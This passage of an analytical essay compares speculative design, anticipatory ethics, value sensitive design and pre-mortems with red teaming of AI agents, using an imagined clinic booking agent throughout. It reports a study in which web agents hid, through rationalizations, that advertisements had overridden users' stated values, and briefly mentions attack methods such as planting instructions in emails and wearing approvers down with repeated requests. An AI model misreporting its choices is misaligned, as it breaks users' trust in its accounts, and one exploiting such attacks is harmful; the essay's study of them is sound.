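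*Organization Matters* also recommends red teaming throughout development, combined with user research. Its interviews show what goes wrong when testing comes late, but they include no comparison with teams that started early. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* is likewise a proposal, and it acknowledges that cybersecurity methods may not transfer well to AI.

### When there is nothing yet to attack

Part of the lifecycle proposal can be carried out before a system exists. At inception, the red team would ask whether the problem requires AI, whom the project might affect and what the system must never be allowed to do. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* also recommends pre-mortems before development begins. Its central question for red teamers, "What did we do, or not do, that could lead to failure", would work equally well in a pre-mortem.

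Supporters of a broader definition of red teaming would deny that it is an anticipatory method under another name. They trace red teaming back to Prussian war games and to a US Army school that taught officers to challenge the assumptions behind a plan. On this account, red teaming included imagining failure long before anyone attacked a chatbot, and AI companies have narrowed the practice. This history is a reasonable defence of using the name broadly, but it does not show that a finding made at a system's inception deserves the same trust as one from a running system.

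A broadened red team is better classified by the source of its evidence than by its name. It has become an anticipatory exercise when its findings rest on people's reasoning about the system rather than on what the system did. A tester who emails the clinic's agent from an unfamiliar address can check the calendar to see whether the agent cancelled the appointment. Before the clinic has bought the agent, colleagues can only discuss how likely that is. By this standard, the work at inception is anticipatory, and so is most of the work at the design stage, unless the team has a prototype to test.

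Ordinary red teaming also involves some anticipation, because someone has to decide which harms go into the brief before anyone attacks the agent, even if they only copy categories from an old dataset. Much of the critics' complaint is that too little effort goes into this step and too few people take part in it. Advocates of anticipatory methods think these methods can improve it.

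## The case for imagining the agent in society: speculative design and anticipatory ethics

Some of the clinic agent's possible harms, such as patients giving up on booking after being charged a fee, depend on how people respond to it over months. Supporters of speculative design and anticipatory technology ethics argue that many deployment harms do, so finding them requires thinking about the agent's surroundings as well as the agent.

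Speculative designers study how participants react to an imagined future, while anticipatory ethicists do most of the reasoning themselves.

### Building a future and putting people in it

Mauri, Bozzon and Colombo (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Design Futures Processes for Ethical Reflection on Technologies*, reviewed 32 published projects that used speculative design, design fiction or similar practices to examine the ethics of a technology. They divide the work into five stages:

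1. Exploration: organizers or participants study the technology and its setting, for example by interviewing likely users.
2. Generation: they turn an imagined future into something people can react to, such as a story, a sketch or a mock product.
3. Interaction: people read the story or use the object, perhaps at an exhibition or at home.
4. Reflection: they discuss or write about what this future would mean.
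5. Analysis: researchers sort the stories and discussions into themes.

Only generation appears in every project. In some, researchers make an object and participants respond to it, while in others the participants write the story. Participants who had created the imagined future themselves usually named its ethical problems during the session. Otherwise, researchers tended to identify the problems afterwards from interviews and transcripts, which leaves more room for their own concerns.

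Projects built around objects mostly identified specific risks, such as privacy breaches or bias. Those built around scenarios more often identified wider social implications or the values people held. Mauri and colleagues suggest that an object narrows attention to one concrete interaction, whereas a story can follow several people through a series of events. The projects also differed in topic, participants and organizers, so the review cannot show that changing the form would change the result. It also cannot show how often the method fails, because it covers only projects that set out to discuss ethics and, by the reviewers' account, succeeded in prompting discussion.

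One of the simplest exercises is the Black Mirror Writers Room, named after a television series about technology going wrong. Participants invent ways a technology could go wrong in the future, with a focus on what happens when it becomes part of society rather than on malfunctions. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, developed the exercise for teaching, and *Generative AI Going Awry* (Brubaker, Fiesler and colleagues, 2024) describes its use in research and industry as well.

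Diefenbach, Stoll and Ullrich (2025), in *Critical Foresight of Human-Computer Interaction*, reviewed 40 methods for foreseeing the harms of new technologies. They rate a related exercise, Black Mirror brainstorming, as needing few resources and class it as one of four methods that deliberately seek dystopian or catastrophic outcomes. Because participants are asked to imagine disasters, a frightening story from such a session is weak evidence that the disaster is likely.

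Microsoft researchers adapted the Writers Room for an agent they were developing called a "Ditto", which looks and sounds like a particular employee and attends meetings in that person's place. In two workshops, the research and engineering team, including interns, imagined how Dittos could go wrong. In one scenario, an employee breaks the limit of one Ditto per person and sends many of them to meetings. He gathers more information than any human could, becomes powerful within the company and realizes that he needs fewer staff.

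A red team could check whether the software enforces the limit of one Ditto. The scenario shows why the limit matters. It also reveals a problem that Microsoft could not solve through design alone, because the companies that buy such a product largely decide how people may use it. John Tang, one of the researchers, says the workshops helped shape the product, though he does not describe a specific change.

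### Bosses, design assistants and a patrol car

"Manager clone agents" resemble Dittos but may also approve requests and make decisions in a manager's name. For *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran six two-hour workshops about these agents with 13 managers and 10 workers. Participants saw no prototype. Each first described three to five occasions at work when a manager's presence or absence had mattered. They then imagined the same occasions with a clone in the manager's place and spent 15 minutes developing a scenario into a story. The other participants responded as if they were managers or workers in that story, and each workshop ended with a general discussion.

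Managers feared being blamed for what a clone said in their name, and workers feared being blamed for following a clone's advice. Workers also expected to lose the weekly updates and small talk that let them show a boss what they have achieved. In one manager's story, he can no longer recall new employees' names or faces. In another story, a worker figures out the goals of his AI boss, "Georgebot", and uses them to get his team more money, an embezzlement he plans to continue at his next company.

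Including both groups exposed disagreements that a manager alone might not have noticed. A vice-president thought a clone could take over induction sessions completely because they were repetitive, but a worker with one or two years' experience wanted a real person there because a new employee has so much to coordinate.

Wadinambiarachchi, Waycott and colleagues (2025), in *Imagining Design Workflows in Agentic AI Futures*, used a more tightly scripted format. They took ten professional designers, one at a time, through 21 story cards about a team designing a hiking app with an agent called Idy. Some cards had a flap that hid the researchers' suggestion, so participants gave their ideas before criticizing it. On one card, Idy blocks access to the design platform for a day so that people can get away from ideas they have already seen.

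The designers wanted to keep control of creative decisions and choose what Idy recorded of their browsing, and most did not want clients to intervene in the creative work. But the sessions produced more useful roles for an agent, such as organizing files and suggesting alternatives, than harms. This is unsurprising, since the story's central question was "What could Idy do?" and eight of the ten designers already had a positive attitude toward AI. The lockout, probably the most striking failure in the study, came from the researchers' script.

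People can also act as adversaries without a running system. In *Fostering Design-Policy Collaboration through Contestation* (Yu, Hoggenmueller and colleagues, 2026), 12 researchers attacked one another's proposals on paper for about two hours. The proposals concerned self-driving vehicles, so the results apply to software agents only by analogy. Two groups drew cards that gave a vehicle a job and a relationship with a person. One group imagined a street-cleaning vehicle that adopts a seven-year-old. The other imagined a corrupt police officer who delays his patrol car's software updates, until the car updates itself and tries to enforce the law against him.

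Each group drew another card naming a policy concern, such as privacy, and chose one thing that could go wrong. The group then split into designers, who proposed a technical fix, and policymakers, who proposed a rule. Next, the policymakers wrote rules that undermined the fix, while the designers complied with the rules in ways that caused new harm.

In the first group, the policymakers proposed subsidies for manufacturers whose vehicles had little conflict with people. The designers responded with a button that turned off the recording of conflicts, so a vehicle could appear peaceful even if it was not. The policymakers then required a government conflict detector in every vehicle, which raised concerns about state surveillance. Yu and colleagues conclude that the interventions moved harm to other people, places and times instead of removing it.

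The table gives examples from the three studies and considers whether someone attacking a working version could have shown each harm.

| Study | Imagined harm | Could an attack show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | A worker exploits the agent's goals to obtain money | Yes |
| Hu and colleagues | Staff search a clone's memory for the manager's mistakes | Yes |
| Hu and colleagues | Nobody accepts blame for a clone's bad advice | Only the bad advice |
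| Hu and colleagues | Workers lose the contact with managers that helps them win promotion | No |
| Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues | Clients change designs in a shared workspace | Yes |
| Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues | The agent records browsing without permission | Yes, but ordinary use would show it too |
| Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues | Designers lose creative control | No |
| Yu and colleagues | People switch off recording to hide conflicts | Yes |
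| Yu and colleagues | Places with poor connections cannot use the vehicles | No, but a test drive could |
| Yu and colleagues | Governments use conflict detection for surveillance | No |

A red team could test the Georgebot story almost as written, by posing as a worker and trying to talk the agent into a larger budget. The case for speculative design is stronger for the harms to careers, creative control and political freedom, because these depend on what people and institutions do over months or years.

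Some of those harms were already familiar, however. Hu and colleagues note as background that employees had expressed concern about job losses and less authentic communication. The workshops showed more precisely where such harms might occur, for instance in the small talk before a meeting, but someone who followed the news could have listed the general worries. None of the three studies included a comparison group, so they cannot show whether the exercise led participants to name more harms.

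Organizers also influence what participants imagine, much as a brief influences a red team. In the final discussions about manager clones, the organizers asked about effects on individuals, teams and organizations, and the published harms fall under almost the same headings. In *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design*, Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues (2026) introduced members of the public to AI agents, then asked them to complete a story in which something "extraordinary" or "awful" had happened with an agent. They acknowledge that their choice of introductory examples could have nudged participants.

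### A year with the clinic agent

A design fiction for the clinic could begin with a mock first-year report from the agent to the practice manager. In it, the calendar is 98% full and patients miss a third fewer appointments. The organizers would give the report to two receptionists, a doctor and several patients, who would each write about the same year from their own point of view.

A receptionist might describe angry patients who blame her for changes logged under reception's name. The doctor might write that the agent fills every cancelled slot within minutes, and that she used to spend those gaps phoning patients with test results. A patient might admit to booking three appointments a week and cancelling the spares 25 hours ahead, just early enough to avoid the fee.

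A red team could confirm that the agent accepts three bookings from one person. Whether this harms anyone depends on how many patients learn the trick, and neither the red team nor the workshop could establish that in advance. But the workshop could suggest that the clinic count duplicate bookings.

The same group could look for flaws in the fix suggested after red teaming, which was to send a confirmation link by phone before any cancellation. A patient with a landline never sees the link, assumes the appointment is cancelled and pays $40 for missing it. A retest with real patients might also reveal this problem, but only if one of them had a landline.

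### Brey's three levels

The philosopher Philip Brey proposed anticipatory technology ethics in 2012. As Diefenbach and colleagues summarize it, the approach considers ethical impacts at the technology, artifact and application levels. The technology level covers a family of techniques, whatever products people make with it. The artifact level covers those products, and the application level covers their use by particular people for particular purposes.

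Analysis at the technology level needs relatively little forecasting because engineers can already describe a technology's general features. At the artifact and application levels, analysts also have to judge which products and uses are likely to appear, for example by surveying experts.

Brey separates identifying ethical issues from evaluating them. To identify issues, analysts compare what they know at each level with a list of moral concerns, such as autonomy, privacy, justice and well-being. To evaluate them, they consider how important and how likely each issue is, and what to do when values conflict. Analysts can therefore record an issue before deciding whether it is serious.

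In the clinic's case, the technology is a language model that acts through people's accounts. Analysts who know nothing about medicine could see that such a system raises a problem of responsibility, because it can take a harmful action that no person approved. They could also see that it has to read messages from strangers to do its work. Both issues would arise with almost any product of this kind.

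At the artifact level, the analysts would examine the booking agent as a product that any clinic might buy. Checking its functions for privacy problems, they would notice that it reads the symptoms patients mention in their emails, although it seldom needs them. They would notice the shared login when they considered fairness to staff. Giving the agent its own account would solve that problem in every clinic that bought the product.

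The application is this clinic, which aims to keep its calendar full and charges a $40 fee. Here the analysts would find the patients who contact the clinic only by telephone and those for whom the fee is a lot of money. If the clinic were the only one in a rural area, patients who disliked the fee would have nowhere else to go, so the same agent could do more harm there than in a city.

In the evaluation stage, the analysts would have to weigh these harms against the benefits of fewer missed appointments, which would leave more time for other patients. They might conclude that the fee is acceptable if a receptionist reviews each charge. Reasonable analysts could disagree, and the procedure does not guarantee that they will ask the patients.

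Diefenbach and colleagues rate anticipatory technology ethics as demanding because it needs experts, time and funding. A single clinic is unlikely to pay for all of it. A vendor or professional association could study the technology and the artifact once for many clinics, leaving each clinic to consider its own patients. The list of moral concerns also limits what analysts find, as a list of target behaviours limits a red team, although a broad concern such as "justice" covers more possible harms than a specific target such as "obtain a patient's address".

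### When "if" becomes "then"

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science, made the best-known objection to this kind of work in 2007, when ethicists were debating nanotechnology. He criticized arguments that suppose a device might become possible, describe a moral problem it would cause, and then treat that problem as one society must face, although nobody has shown that the device is coming. Nordmann also worried that imagined problems take attention away from present ones.

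The clinic's workshop could easily make the same mistake. A participant might suggest that if patients come to trust the agent completely, they will stop checking their appointments. At the next meeting, the managers might discuss who is liable when patients stop checking, without first asking whether patients trust the agent at all.

Defenders of anticipatory ethics reply that analysts should stay within a "technological horizon", the range of futures that people can understand reasonably well from today's AI systems and institutions. Analysts assume a plausible extension of an existing system, keep the society around it roughly as it is, and ask which features would make particular harms or benefits more likely, without forecasting how everything will turn out. On this approach, a goal of keeping the calendar full makes patients who book by telephone more likely to lose out, but a clinic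 can prevent that by reserving slots for them.

The clinic agent is well within this horizon, because every part of it already exists. Schneiders and colleagues tried a practical check for less obvious cases. Participants in their first two workshops had made 14 mock agents with accompanying stories. At a third workshop, 43 people from government, industry and other organizations placed a selection of these on a timeline from 2025 to 2035 and discussed whether they would work. Such a check tests the "if", but it gives little evidence about whether the imagined harm would follow.

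The harms people find in a story shouldn't be rejected just because the story is unrealistic. A street-cleaning vehicle that adopts a child is far beyond what we can reasonably expect, but the group that imagined it noticed that people who control a recording can hide misconduct. The same would be true of an office agent whose user can delete its logs. A better check is to remove the fantastic parts of the story and see whether the harm still makes sense.

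In if-then predictions about AI agents, the "if" is often easier to defend than the "then", since companies already use agents. The "then" depends on people's behaviour and assumes that society stays roughly the same. If patients start using their own agents to book appointments, for instance, predictions based on how people write emails may soon be out of date.

Concern about future harms need not reduce concern about present ones, and may sometimes increase it. But the worry that it diverts attention is partly practical, because a clinic may be able to afford a workshop or a red team but not both.

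### Too early to know, too late to change

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma that is an argument both for and against anticipatory methods. As Diefenbach and colleagues explain, people can easily change a technology early on, but they don't yet know enough about its consequences to justify doing so. By the time the harm is obvious, the technology has become part of society and is much harder to control.

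Supporters use the dilemma to argue for starting early. Before the clinic buys its agent, the manager can ask for a separate login or leave out the power to charge cards. A year later, such changes may be harder because staff rely on the fee income and the clinic has closed its second telephone line. But the dilemma also implies that early judgements will often be wrong. If the manager removes the fee to prevent a harm that would never have occurred, the clinic loses a useful way to reduce missed appointments.

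Software eases part of the dilemma because a clinic can withdraw a permission in an afternoon, but the clinic cannot rehire receptionists or win back patients that quickly. Anticipatory work is therefore most useful for decisions that are hard to reverse, and less useful for settings the clinic can safely test and change. Collingridge recommended keeping decisions easy to correct, which makes accurate prediction less important.

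### Stories that make no prediction

Many designers would object to judging their stories by whether they come true. Hu and colleagues say they treated exaggerations in the stories "not as predictions but as windows into participants' organizational imaginaries", meaning how participants picture their workplaces. They add that real manager clones may turn out differently. Mauri and colleagues likewise describe how projects prompt ethical reflection, but they don't try to determine which approach works best.

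This modesty gives designers a good answer to Nordmann, but it also limits what supporters can claim. If a story makes no prediction, it can't be judged a success or a failure by whether a similar harm later occurs. Anyone who says that a workshop surfaced a harm that red teaming missed is claiming that the agent could cause that harm. These designers don't make that claim, and supporting it takes evidence from outside the story.

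Designers could instead point to decisions that their work changed. This standard is fair but hard to apply, because a prevented harm leaves no incident to count. Supporters of anticipatory ethics sometimes credit early warnings about biased algorithms with limiting the damage. They may be right, but some of the best-known warnings came from tests of facial-analysis products that were already on sale, so the example supports testing working systems at least as much as imagining future ones.

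## The case for starting from people's values: value sensitive design

Value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and others at the University of Washington have developed since the mid-1990s, gives designers a way to turn a worry into a feature. They need this if they want to show that their work changed a decision. The method treats a possible harm as a sign that the design fails to support something that matters to the people it affects. Supporters expect it to find harms that no attacker has a reason to cause, including harms that occur when a system works as intended.

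### Three kinds of investigation

Friedman, Kahn and Borning, in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, define a value as whatever a person or group considers important in life, though they concentrate on values with moral weight, such as privacy and fairness. Designers carry out three kinds of investigation, and repeat them as they learn more:

- In a conceptual investigation, they work out whom the system affects, which values are at stake and what each value means.
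- In an empirical investigation, they study people through interviews, surveys, observation or experiments, partly to see whether people do what they say.
- In a technical investigation, they examine how a technology's features help or hinder a value, or design new features to support it.

An early project on cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer, used all three. The researchers broke informed consent down into five criteria: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and a clear chance to agree or refuse. They judged five years of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer against these criteria. In 1999 the browsers still accepted every cookie by default and gave users no explanation of what harm a cookie might do. So the team redesigned the Mozilla browser, adding a sidebar that showed each cookie as a website set it, with third-party cookies in red.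 Users could click on a cookie to manage it.

Trials of the redesign led the team to add a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, because people who face too many requests for consent may start answering automatically. More than twenty years later, Microsoft's red teamers exploited much the same weakness in AI agents by wearing approvers down with repeated requests. A designer who knew the browser work could have anticipated this, but the browser team learned it by testing working software, so the example doesn't show that imagination alone would have been enough.

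### Stakeholders, values, time and pervasiveness

Friedman and colleagues argue that designers often ignore indirect stakeholders. The makers of computerized medical records, for example, thought about insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses but gave too little attention to patients' privacy.

In another project, researchers showed live video of a public plaza on large screens in windowless offices to see whether the view would help the people working there. They realized early on that strangers could watch anyone who crossed the plaza. They surveyed 750 of these passers-by and interviewed 30, and found that more women than men were worried about their privacy. Nobody could have exposed this harm by attacking the system, because it occurred when the system worked as intended.

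In *Envisioning systemic effects on persons and society throughout interactive system design*, Nathan, Friedman and colleagues (2008) proposed four criteria to help designers think about long-term effects. The criteria later became the basis for the Envisioning Cards, a set of 32 cards that each pair a theme with a short design activity. The table applies the criteria to the clinic's booking agent.

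| Criterion | What designers consider | What they might notice at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholders | Effects on users and on people who never use the system | A woman drives her father to his appointments, but the agent tells only him when it moves one |
| Values | What these people consider important | Patients describe symptoms to "reception" and may not want other staff to read them |
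| Time | Effects that appear once the system is no longer new | New receptionists never learn to run the calendar by hand, so they cannot take over if the agent fails |
| Pervasiveness | Effects of widespread adoption | Patients join the waiting list at every clinic in town, so the agents keep offering slots to people who have already seen a doctor |

A tester with a copy of the agent could confirm the first problem in minutes, but the loss of skill at reception would take years to appear.

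Almost anyone can count as an indirect stakeholder. In *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (2017), Friedman, Hendry and Borning advise designers to list as many groups as they can, then prioritize those the system affects strongly and large groups it affects somewhat.

### What the agent writes in the calendar

Values often conflict. Friedman and colleagues point out that a shared calendar showing every detail makes it easy for coworkers to hold one another accountable but leaves them little privacy.

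The clinic has a similar problem. Receptionists want to know why the agent moved an appointment, because patients blame them for it. The simplest solution is to copy the patient's message into the calendar entry, but then everyone who uses the calendar can read about the patient's symptoms. The clinic has to choose what the agent will record:

1. the change and the patient's full message
2. only the change
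3. the change, a reason from a fixed list, and a link to the message that only receptionists can open

For such choices, the 2017 survey describes a procedure called value dams and flows. Designers first discard any option that even a small share of stakeholders strongly object to (the threshold was roughly 7% to 10% in past projects), then favour the remaining options that many people like. Researchers used the procedure to compare ways of securing heart implants. They showed patients mock-ups, including a password on a bracelet and another tattooed on the skin, and dropped the approaches patients objected to.

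Suppose the clinic consults 38 patients and its two receptionists. Six patients strongly object to the first option, so the clinic drops it. Both receptionists strongly object to the second, but they are only 5% of the 40 people consulted, so the clinic keeps that option unless it counts receptionists separately. Friedman and colleagues call the choice of threshold an open research question, and this example suggests that the choice of group matters as much.

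If the clinic does count them separately, only the third option remains. Doctors who want to know why a patient's appointment moved will have to ask reception. That is a real drawback, but the clinic gets a rule that engineers can implement: no text written by a patient may appear in the calendar. A red team looking for private data might have broken into the calendar, but it would have had little reason to ask whether the clinic's own doctors should see the messages.

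### Judgment Call

*Judgment Call the Game* (Ballard, Chappell and Kennedy, 2019) is a much lighter exercise that a team can do in an hour. It combines value sensitive design with design fiction and is meant for people who work on technology. Microsoft's *Responsible innovation* toolkit for developers bases its version of the game on the company's six AI principles: fairness, privacy and security, reliability and safety, transparency, inclusion, and accountability.

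According to *Judgment Call The Game*, a guide to the method, players choose a product or an invented scenario and list its direct, indirect and excluded stakeholders. They then draw cards that specify a stakeholder, an ethical principle and a rating. Each player writes a review of the product from that stakeholder's point of view, and the group discusses the concerns the reviews raise. IoF2020's *Game Rules*, an adaptation for farming and food products, calls for three to eight players and 60 to 90 minutes.

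At the clinic, a player might draw the cards "two stars", "inclusion" and "patient's daughter". She could write a review saying that she tried to cancel her father's appointment while he was in hospital, but the agent did not recognize her address and charged him $40. The clinic might then let patients name someone to act for them. That would also give attackers a new person to impersonate, so a red team should test the change.

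The main weakness is that the daughter is not playing. The farming rules, for example, assume a mixed team from one company. Friedman and colleagues warn that invented user profiles tend to produce stereotypes, and invented reviewers carry the same risk. The rating card also sets in advance how unhappy the reviewer will be, so an angry review is not evidence that the harm is likely. Microsoft's toolkit includes a separate exercise, Community Jury, in which people affected by a technology learn about it from experts and give feedback on the design.

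An essay on Microsoft's design site, also called *Responsible innovation*, defends the game for a different reason, arguing that many people avoid conflict and that a game can make difficult conversations feel safer. This would be useful even if players thought of no new harms, since some may already know about a harm but be reluctant to mention it.

### 73,093 posts about OpenClaw

In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied value sensitive design to an agent that people were already using. They collected 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments from January 31 to April 26, 2026 that mentioned OpenClaw, the framework used in *Agents of Chaos*. A language model selected those in which people described their own experience. GPT-5 mini then chose one passage from each and labelled the main value at stake, the aspect of the agent involved, whether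 the value was met, and any consequence the writer reported. This produced 73,093 usable posts, including 44,767 with a reported consequence.

The researchers used 21 values. They took twelve from a list of thirteen that Friedman and colleagues had published, leaving out courtesy. They added nine more, including affordability, dependability and meaningful human control, after reading a sample of 50 posts. The 18 aspects of the agent included its underlying model, its memory, its permissions, the resources it used and the points at which it asked for approval.

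Six people working in pairs checked the model's labels on 400 posts. They agreed with its choice of value 94% of the time, its choice of aspect 90% and its judgement of whether the value was met 99%. These figures probably overstate the model's accuracy, because the checkers saw its labels before deciding and the researchers had used the same posts to refine their categories. The model was also much less reliable on rare values. It scored only 0.64 for values on a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and counts rare and common values equally. The broad patterns are therefore more trustworthy than the figure for any rare value, such as informed consent.

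Autonomy and dependability were the most common values, each accounting for about a fifth of posts. The value at stake was met in 54.6% of posts overall, but this share varied widely depending on the consequence people described.

| Consequence | Posts | Value met |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved or lost | 5,332 | 76.1% |
| Task effectiveness: whether the agent did the job, and how well | 18,646 | 67.7% |
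| Resource burden: money and other metered resources | 6,955 | 34.7% |
| Supervision: the effort of watching and checking the agent | 1,914 | 29.4% |
| Risk exposure: actual or expected harm to data, systems or legal compliance | 1,026 | 10.7% |

These figures are not failure rates. A post counted as risk exposure only if its writer reported harm or clearly expected it, so a low figure was almost inevitable. The model also marked a value as unmet if it was only threatened. Ma and colleagues found that people who wrote about risk usually described access they had given the agent rather than damage they had suffered, which means few of these posts would count as realized harm.

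The posts are more informative about where problems arise. Concerns about cost, access, oversight and ease of use mostly involved conditions that users set before or around a task: what the agent could spend and reach, what it recorded, when it had to ask and how they installed it. Of all 18 aspects, resource use had the lowest share of met values, at 35.3%. One user discovered they were paying for 48 automatic checks a day to see whether anything was scheduled.

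The results for oversight are more mixed. Values were met in 67.7% of posts about approval and intervention and 56.4% of posts about logs and other records, both above the overall average. Users were happy to set a rule in advance, such as requiring a person's approval before anything is sent, or to read a record afterwards. They complained when the agent interrupted to ask about something they had already approved, or sent the approval request to a machine with no screen.

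Ma and colleagues write that the agent evaluations they reviewed do not cover these conditions. Most measure whether an agent completes a task, while the security studies they cite measure how easily attackers can exploit the agent. The posts are therefore good evidence that a focus on values finds different problems. A red team trying to plant instructions in an email would have no reason to report the cost of those 48 checks.

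However, anyone who ran the agent for a week and read the bill would have noticed that cost, even without knowing anything about value sensitive design. Some complaints were also ordinary security findings, such as one user's warning that the default settings gave full control of the agent to anyone who found the machine's address. The study does not separate the benefit of thinking about values from the benefit of listening to users.

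The study also cannot show that a workshop would have foreseen these problems. The researchers applied the method after the agent was released, and their sample was early adopters who chose to post, some of whom may have posted many times. They kept only first-person accounts of using the agent, which excludes people affected by someone else's agent. The study so offers almost no evidence about indirect stakeholders, the group value sensitive design could help most.

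### Who chooses the values

*From design intentions to critical practice* (Pozzi and Tacq, 2024) describes value sensitive design as a top-down process, in which designers start with the ethical effects they want and derive technical specifications from them. If they start with the wrong values, the specifications may be wrong too. A published list of thirteen values could make this worse by encouraging every team to start from the same ones.

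Friedman and colleagues reply that theirs is "definitely not intended as a complete list". The 2017 survey acknowledges that people can misuse such lists to favour some values over equally important ones, and it recommends asking stakeholders directly as well. In one project, homeless young people wrote their own scenarios about how mobile phones might keep them safe.

The survey also recommends that designers separate their own values from those of the project and its stakeholders. The designers of one urban planning simulation leaned toward protecting the environment, but the project was committed to treating economic development even-handedly. They scheduled regular reviews to make sure the project kept that commitment.

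The OpenClaw study partly supports each side. The nine values that the researchers added account for 60% of the posts, so a team that relied on the published list could have overlooked much of what users cared about. Yet the researchers needed only 50 posts to find the gaps, which suggests that the list is easy to correct. They then excluded 704 posts because the model had found a value outside their 21 categories. Those posts make up less than 1% of the total, but a team searching for overlooked harms should probably read them first.

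### From a value to a requirement

Even a well-chosen value can be too vague to build into an agent. Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) note in *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* that a value such as sustainability can call for different actions in different situations. They gave four web agents 14 everyday tasks, such as booking a flight, on copies of real websites, and added instructions expressing one of 12 values or preferences. The instructions steered the agents toward matching choices, but discounts and advertisements often overrode them, and the agents then gave rationalizations that hid the change. Telling the clinic's agent to respect privacy would therefore be weak protection on its own.

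Defenders can answer that stating a value is only the method's first step. The browser researchers turned consent into criteria and then into a sidebar, and the clinic turned privacy into a rule about calendar entries that ordinary software can enforce, whatever the model decides. Ma and colleagues make similar proposals for OpenClaw, including narrow access by default and a spending limit that the agent cannot exceed. They add that their data do not show that narrower access would have prevented an incident.

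This answer works better for some values than others. Friedman and colleagues define trust as a relationship between people, in which someone is vulnerable to others but believes they will do no harm. The clinic could count the agent's booking errors, but a low count would not show that patients believe the clinic means well, so the clinic would have to ask them.

Friedman and colleagues also expect new values and conflicts to emerge after people start using a system, and they advise designers to make the system easy to change. The clinic's practice manager should not have to pay the vendor for a new version to edit the list of reasons or decide who can open patients' messages.

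## The case for assuming failure in advance: pre-mortems

A pre-mortem takes one meeting of people who already know the plan, while value sensitive design can involve months of interviews and surveys. Supporters of pre-mortems say that people in the meeting will name problems they would otherwise have overlooked or kept to themselves.

Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes a typical session:

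1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone works alone and writes down every reason they can think of, especially reasons they would normally be too polite to mention.
4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and they keep going round until the group has recorded them all.
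5. After the session, the project manager reviews the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a project has already failed and explain why, instead of discussing what might go wrong as they would in an ordinary review. Klein thinks this helps for two reasons. First, people find more explanations for an event when they imagine that it has already happened, which psychologists call prospective hindsight. Second, it makes dissent safe, because finding fault with the project is no longer disloyal once the leader has declared it a failure.

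In Klein's best example, a team was preparing to give military planners new algorithms for air campaigns. One member had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting, but in the pre-mortem he pointed out that an algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers had already written a much faster shortcut and had been reluctant to mention it. The pre-mortem brought out what individual members already knew, but it revealed nothing that was new to the whole team. The findings of a pre-mortem therefore depend heavily on who attends.

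The leader's announcement also gives no information about which failures are likely. In *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, Miller and Rosenblum (2017) deal with this by having participants judge which of their listed failures are at all likely before suggesting changes to the plan.

### A pre-mortem at the clinic

Suppose the practice manager, two receptionists, a doctor and an engineer from the vendor meet a week before the booking agent starts work. The manager tells them that a year has passed and the clinic has had to switch the agent off. Their lists might include these answers:

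| Why the agent "failed" | What the answer concerns | Possible fix |
|---|---|---|
| On a hectic day reception marked nobody as arrived, so the agent charged 31 patients $40 each | Permissions | Hold all charges for review if more than three patients seem to have missed appointments |
| The agent deleted a week of appointments, and the clinic's only copy of the calendar had deleted them too | Backups | Save a separate copy every night and practise restoring it |
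| After a month without mistakes, the receptionists stopped reading the daily summary | Staff habits | Have someone check ten of the agent's changes every Friday |
| The manager heard about wrongful fees but kept the rule, because the fees were paying for the agent | Incentives | Let one of the doctors decide on refunds |

The engineer could check the first two answers in an afternoon by leaving a day's arrivals blank on a test copy and then trying to restore a deleted week. A red team might never try either, because no outsider's message causes the false charges and the backup matters only after something else has gone wrong. The other two answers depend on how people behave once they are used to the agent, which nobody can test before launch.

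The fourth answer is also the hardest to say aloud. A receptionist probably wouldn't raise it in an ordinary meeting, and she might not raise it in a pre-mortem run by the manager either. Unsigned lists would help, though they would change Klein's procedure.

### A tablet from the library

*Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System* (Bettin, Steelman and colleagues, 2022) describes two pre-mortems that a six-person team at Michigan Technological University ran on a system that, like the clinic's, depends on both software and people. The team planned to lend tablets through libraries so that people with little computer experience could get help from a tutor by video. One pre-mortem covered the tutoring session and the other borrowing and returning the tablet. Together they took about an hour and a half.

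The team listed 30 failures and 33 solutions. Some failures were technical, such as dropped connections and a lost charger. Others involved people, such as a librarian making the tablet sound difficult or a borrower giving up on a working tablet because they found it slow. Through the discussion, the team realized that it had worked only with librarians who were already enthusiastic about the project, so it planned a demonstration mode for less confident staff.

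The team counted 15 of the solutions as ideas that no member had considered before. It did not count the new failures, so we can't tell how many of the risks were new. The team also had no comparison group, and six people might have produced much the same list by discussing ordinary risks for 90 minutes. Bettin and colleagues say that a pre-mortem does not guarantee a complete list and should not replace more deliberate methods where the hazards are high.

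### What the 30% refers to

Many descriptions of the pre-mortem cite the same 30% figure. Klein wrote that 1989 research by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". This misreports the finding. Collins explains in *The premortem* that people in the study gave about 30% more reasons when they imagined that an event had certainly happened than when they considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of those reasons, so the extra ones could all be wrong.

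Later writers have moved further from the original result. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a paper about helping a health centre's patients stop smoking, describes the gain as an improvement in how accurately people identify future outcomes. The Alliance for Decision Education presents the figure as a probability instead of a gain, telling readers that people who imagine an event has already occurred have "a 30% chance of correctly identifying future outcomes".

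The comparison Collins describes also changes two things at once, making the event certain and having people look back on it instead of forward to it. Collins emphasizes certainty and gives no separate figure for looking back, so the 30% cannot be credited to looking back alone. If certainty is what helps, a leader could say that the project is going to fail, without asking anyone to imagine looking back from next year.

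### Confidence

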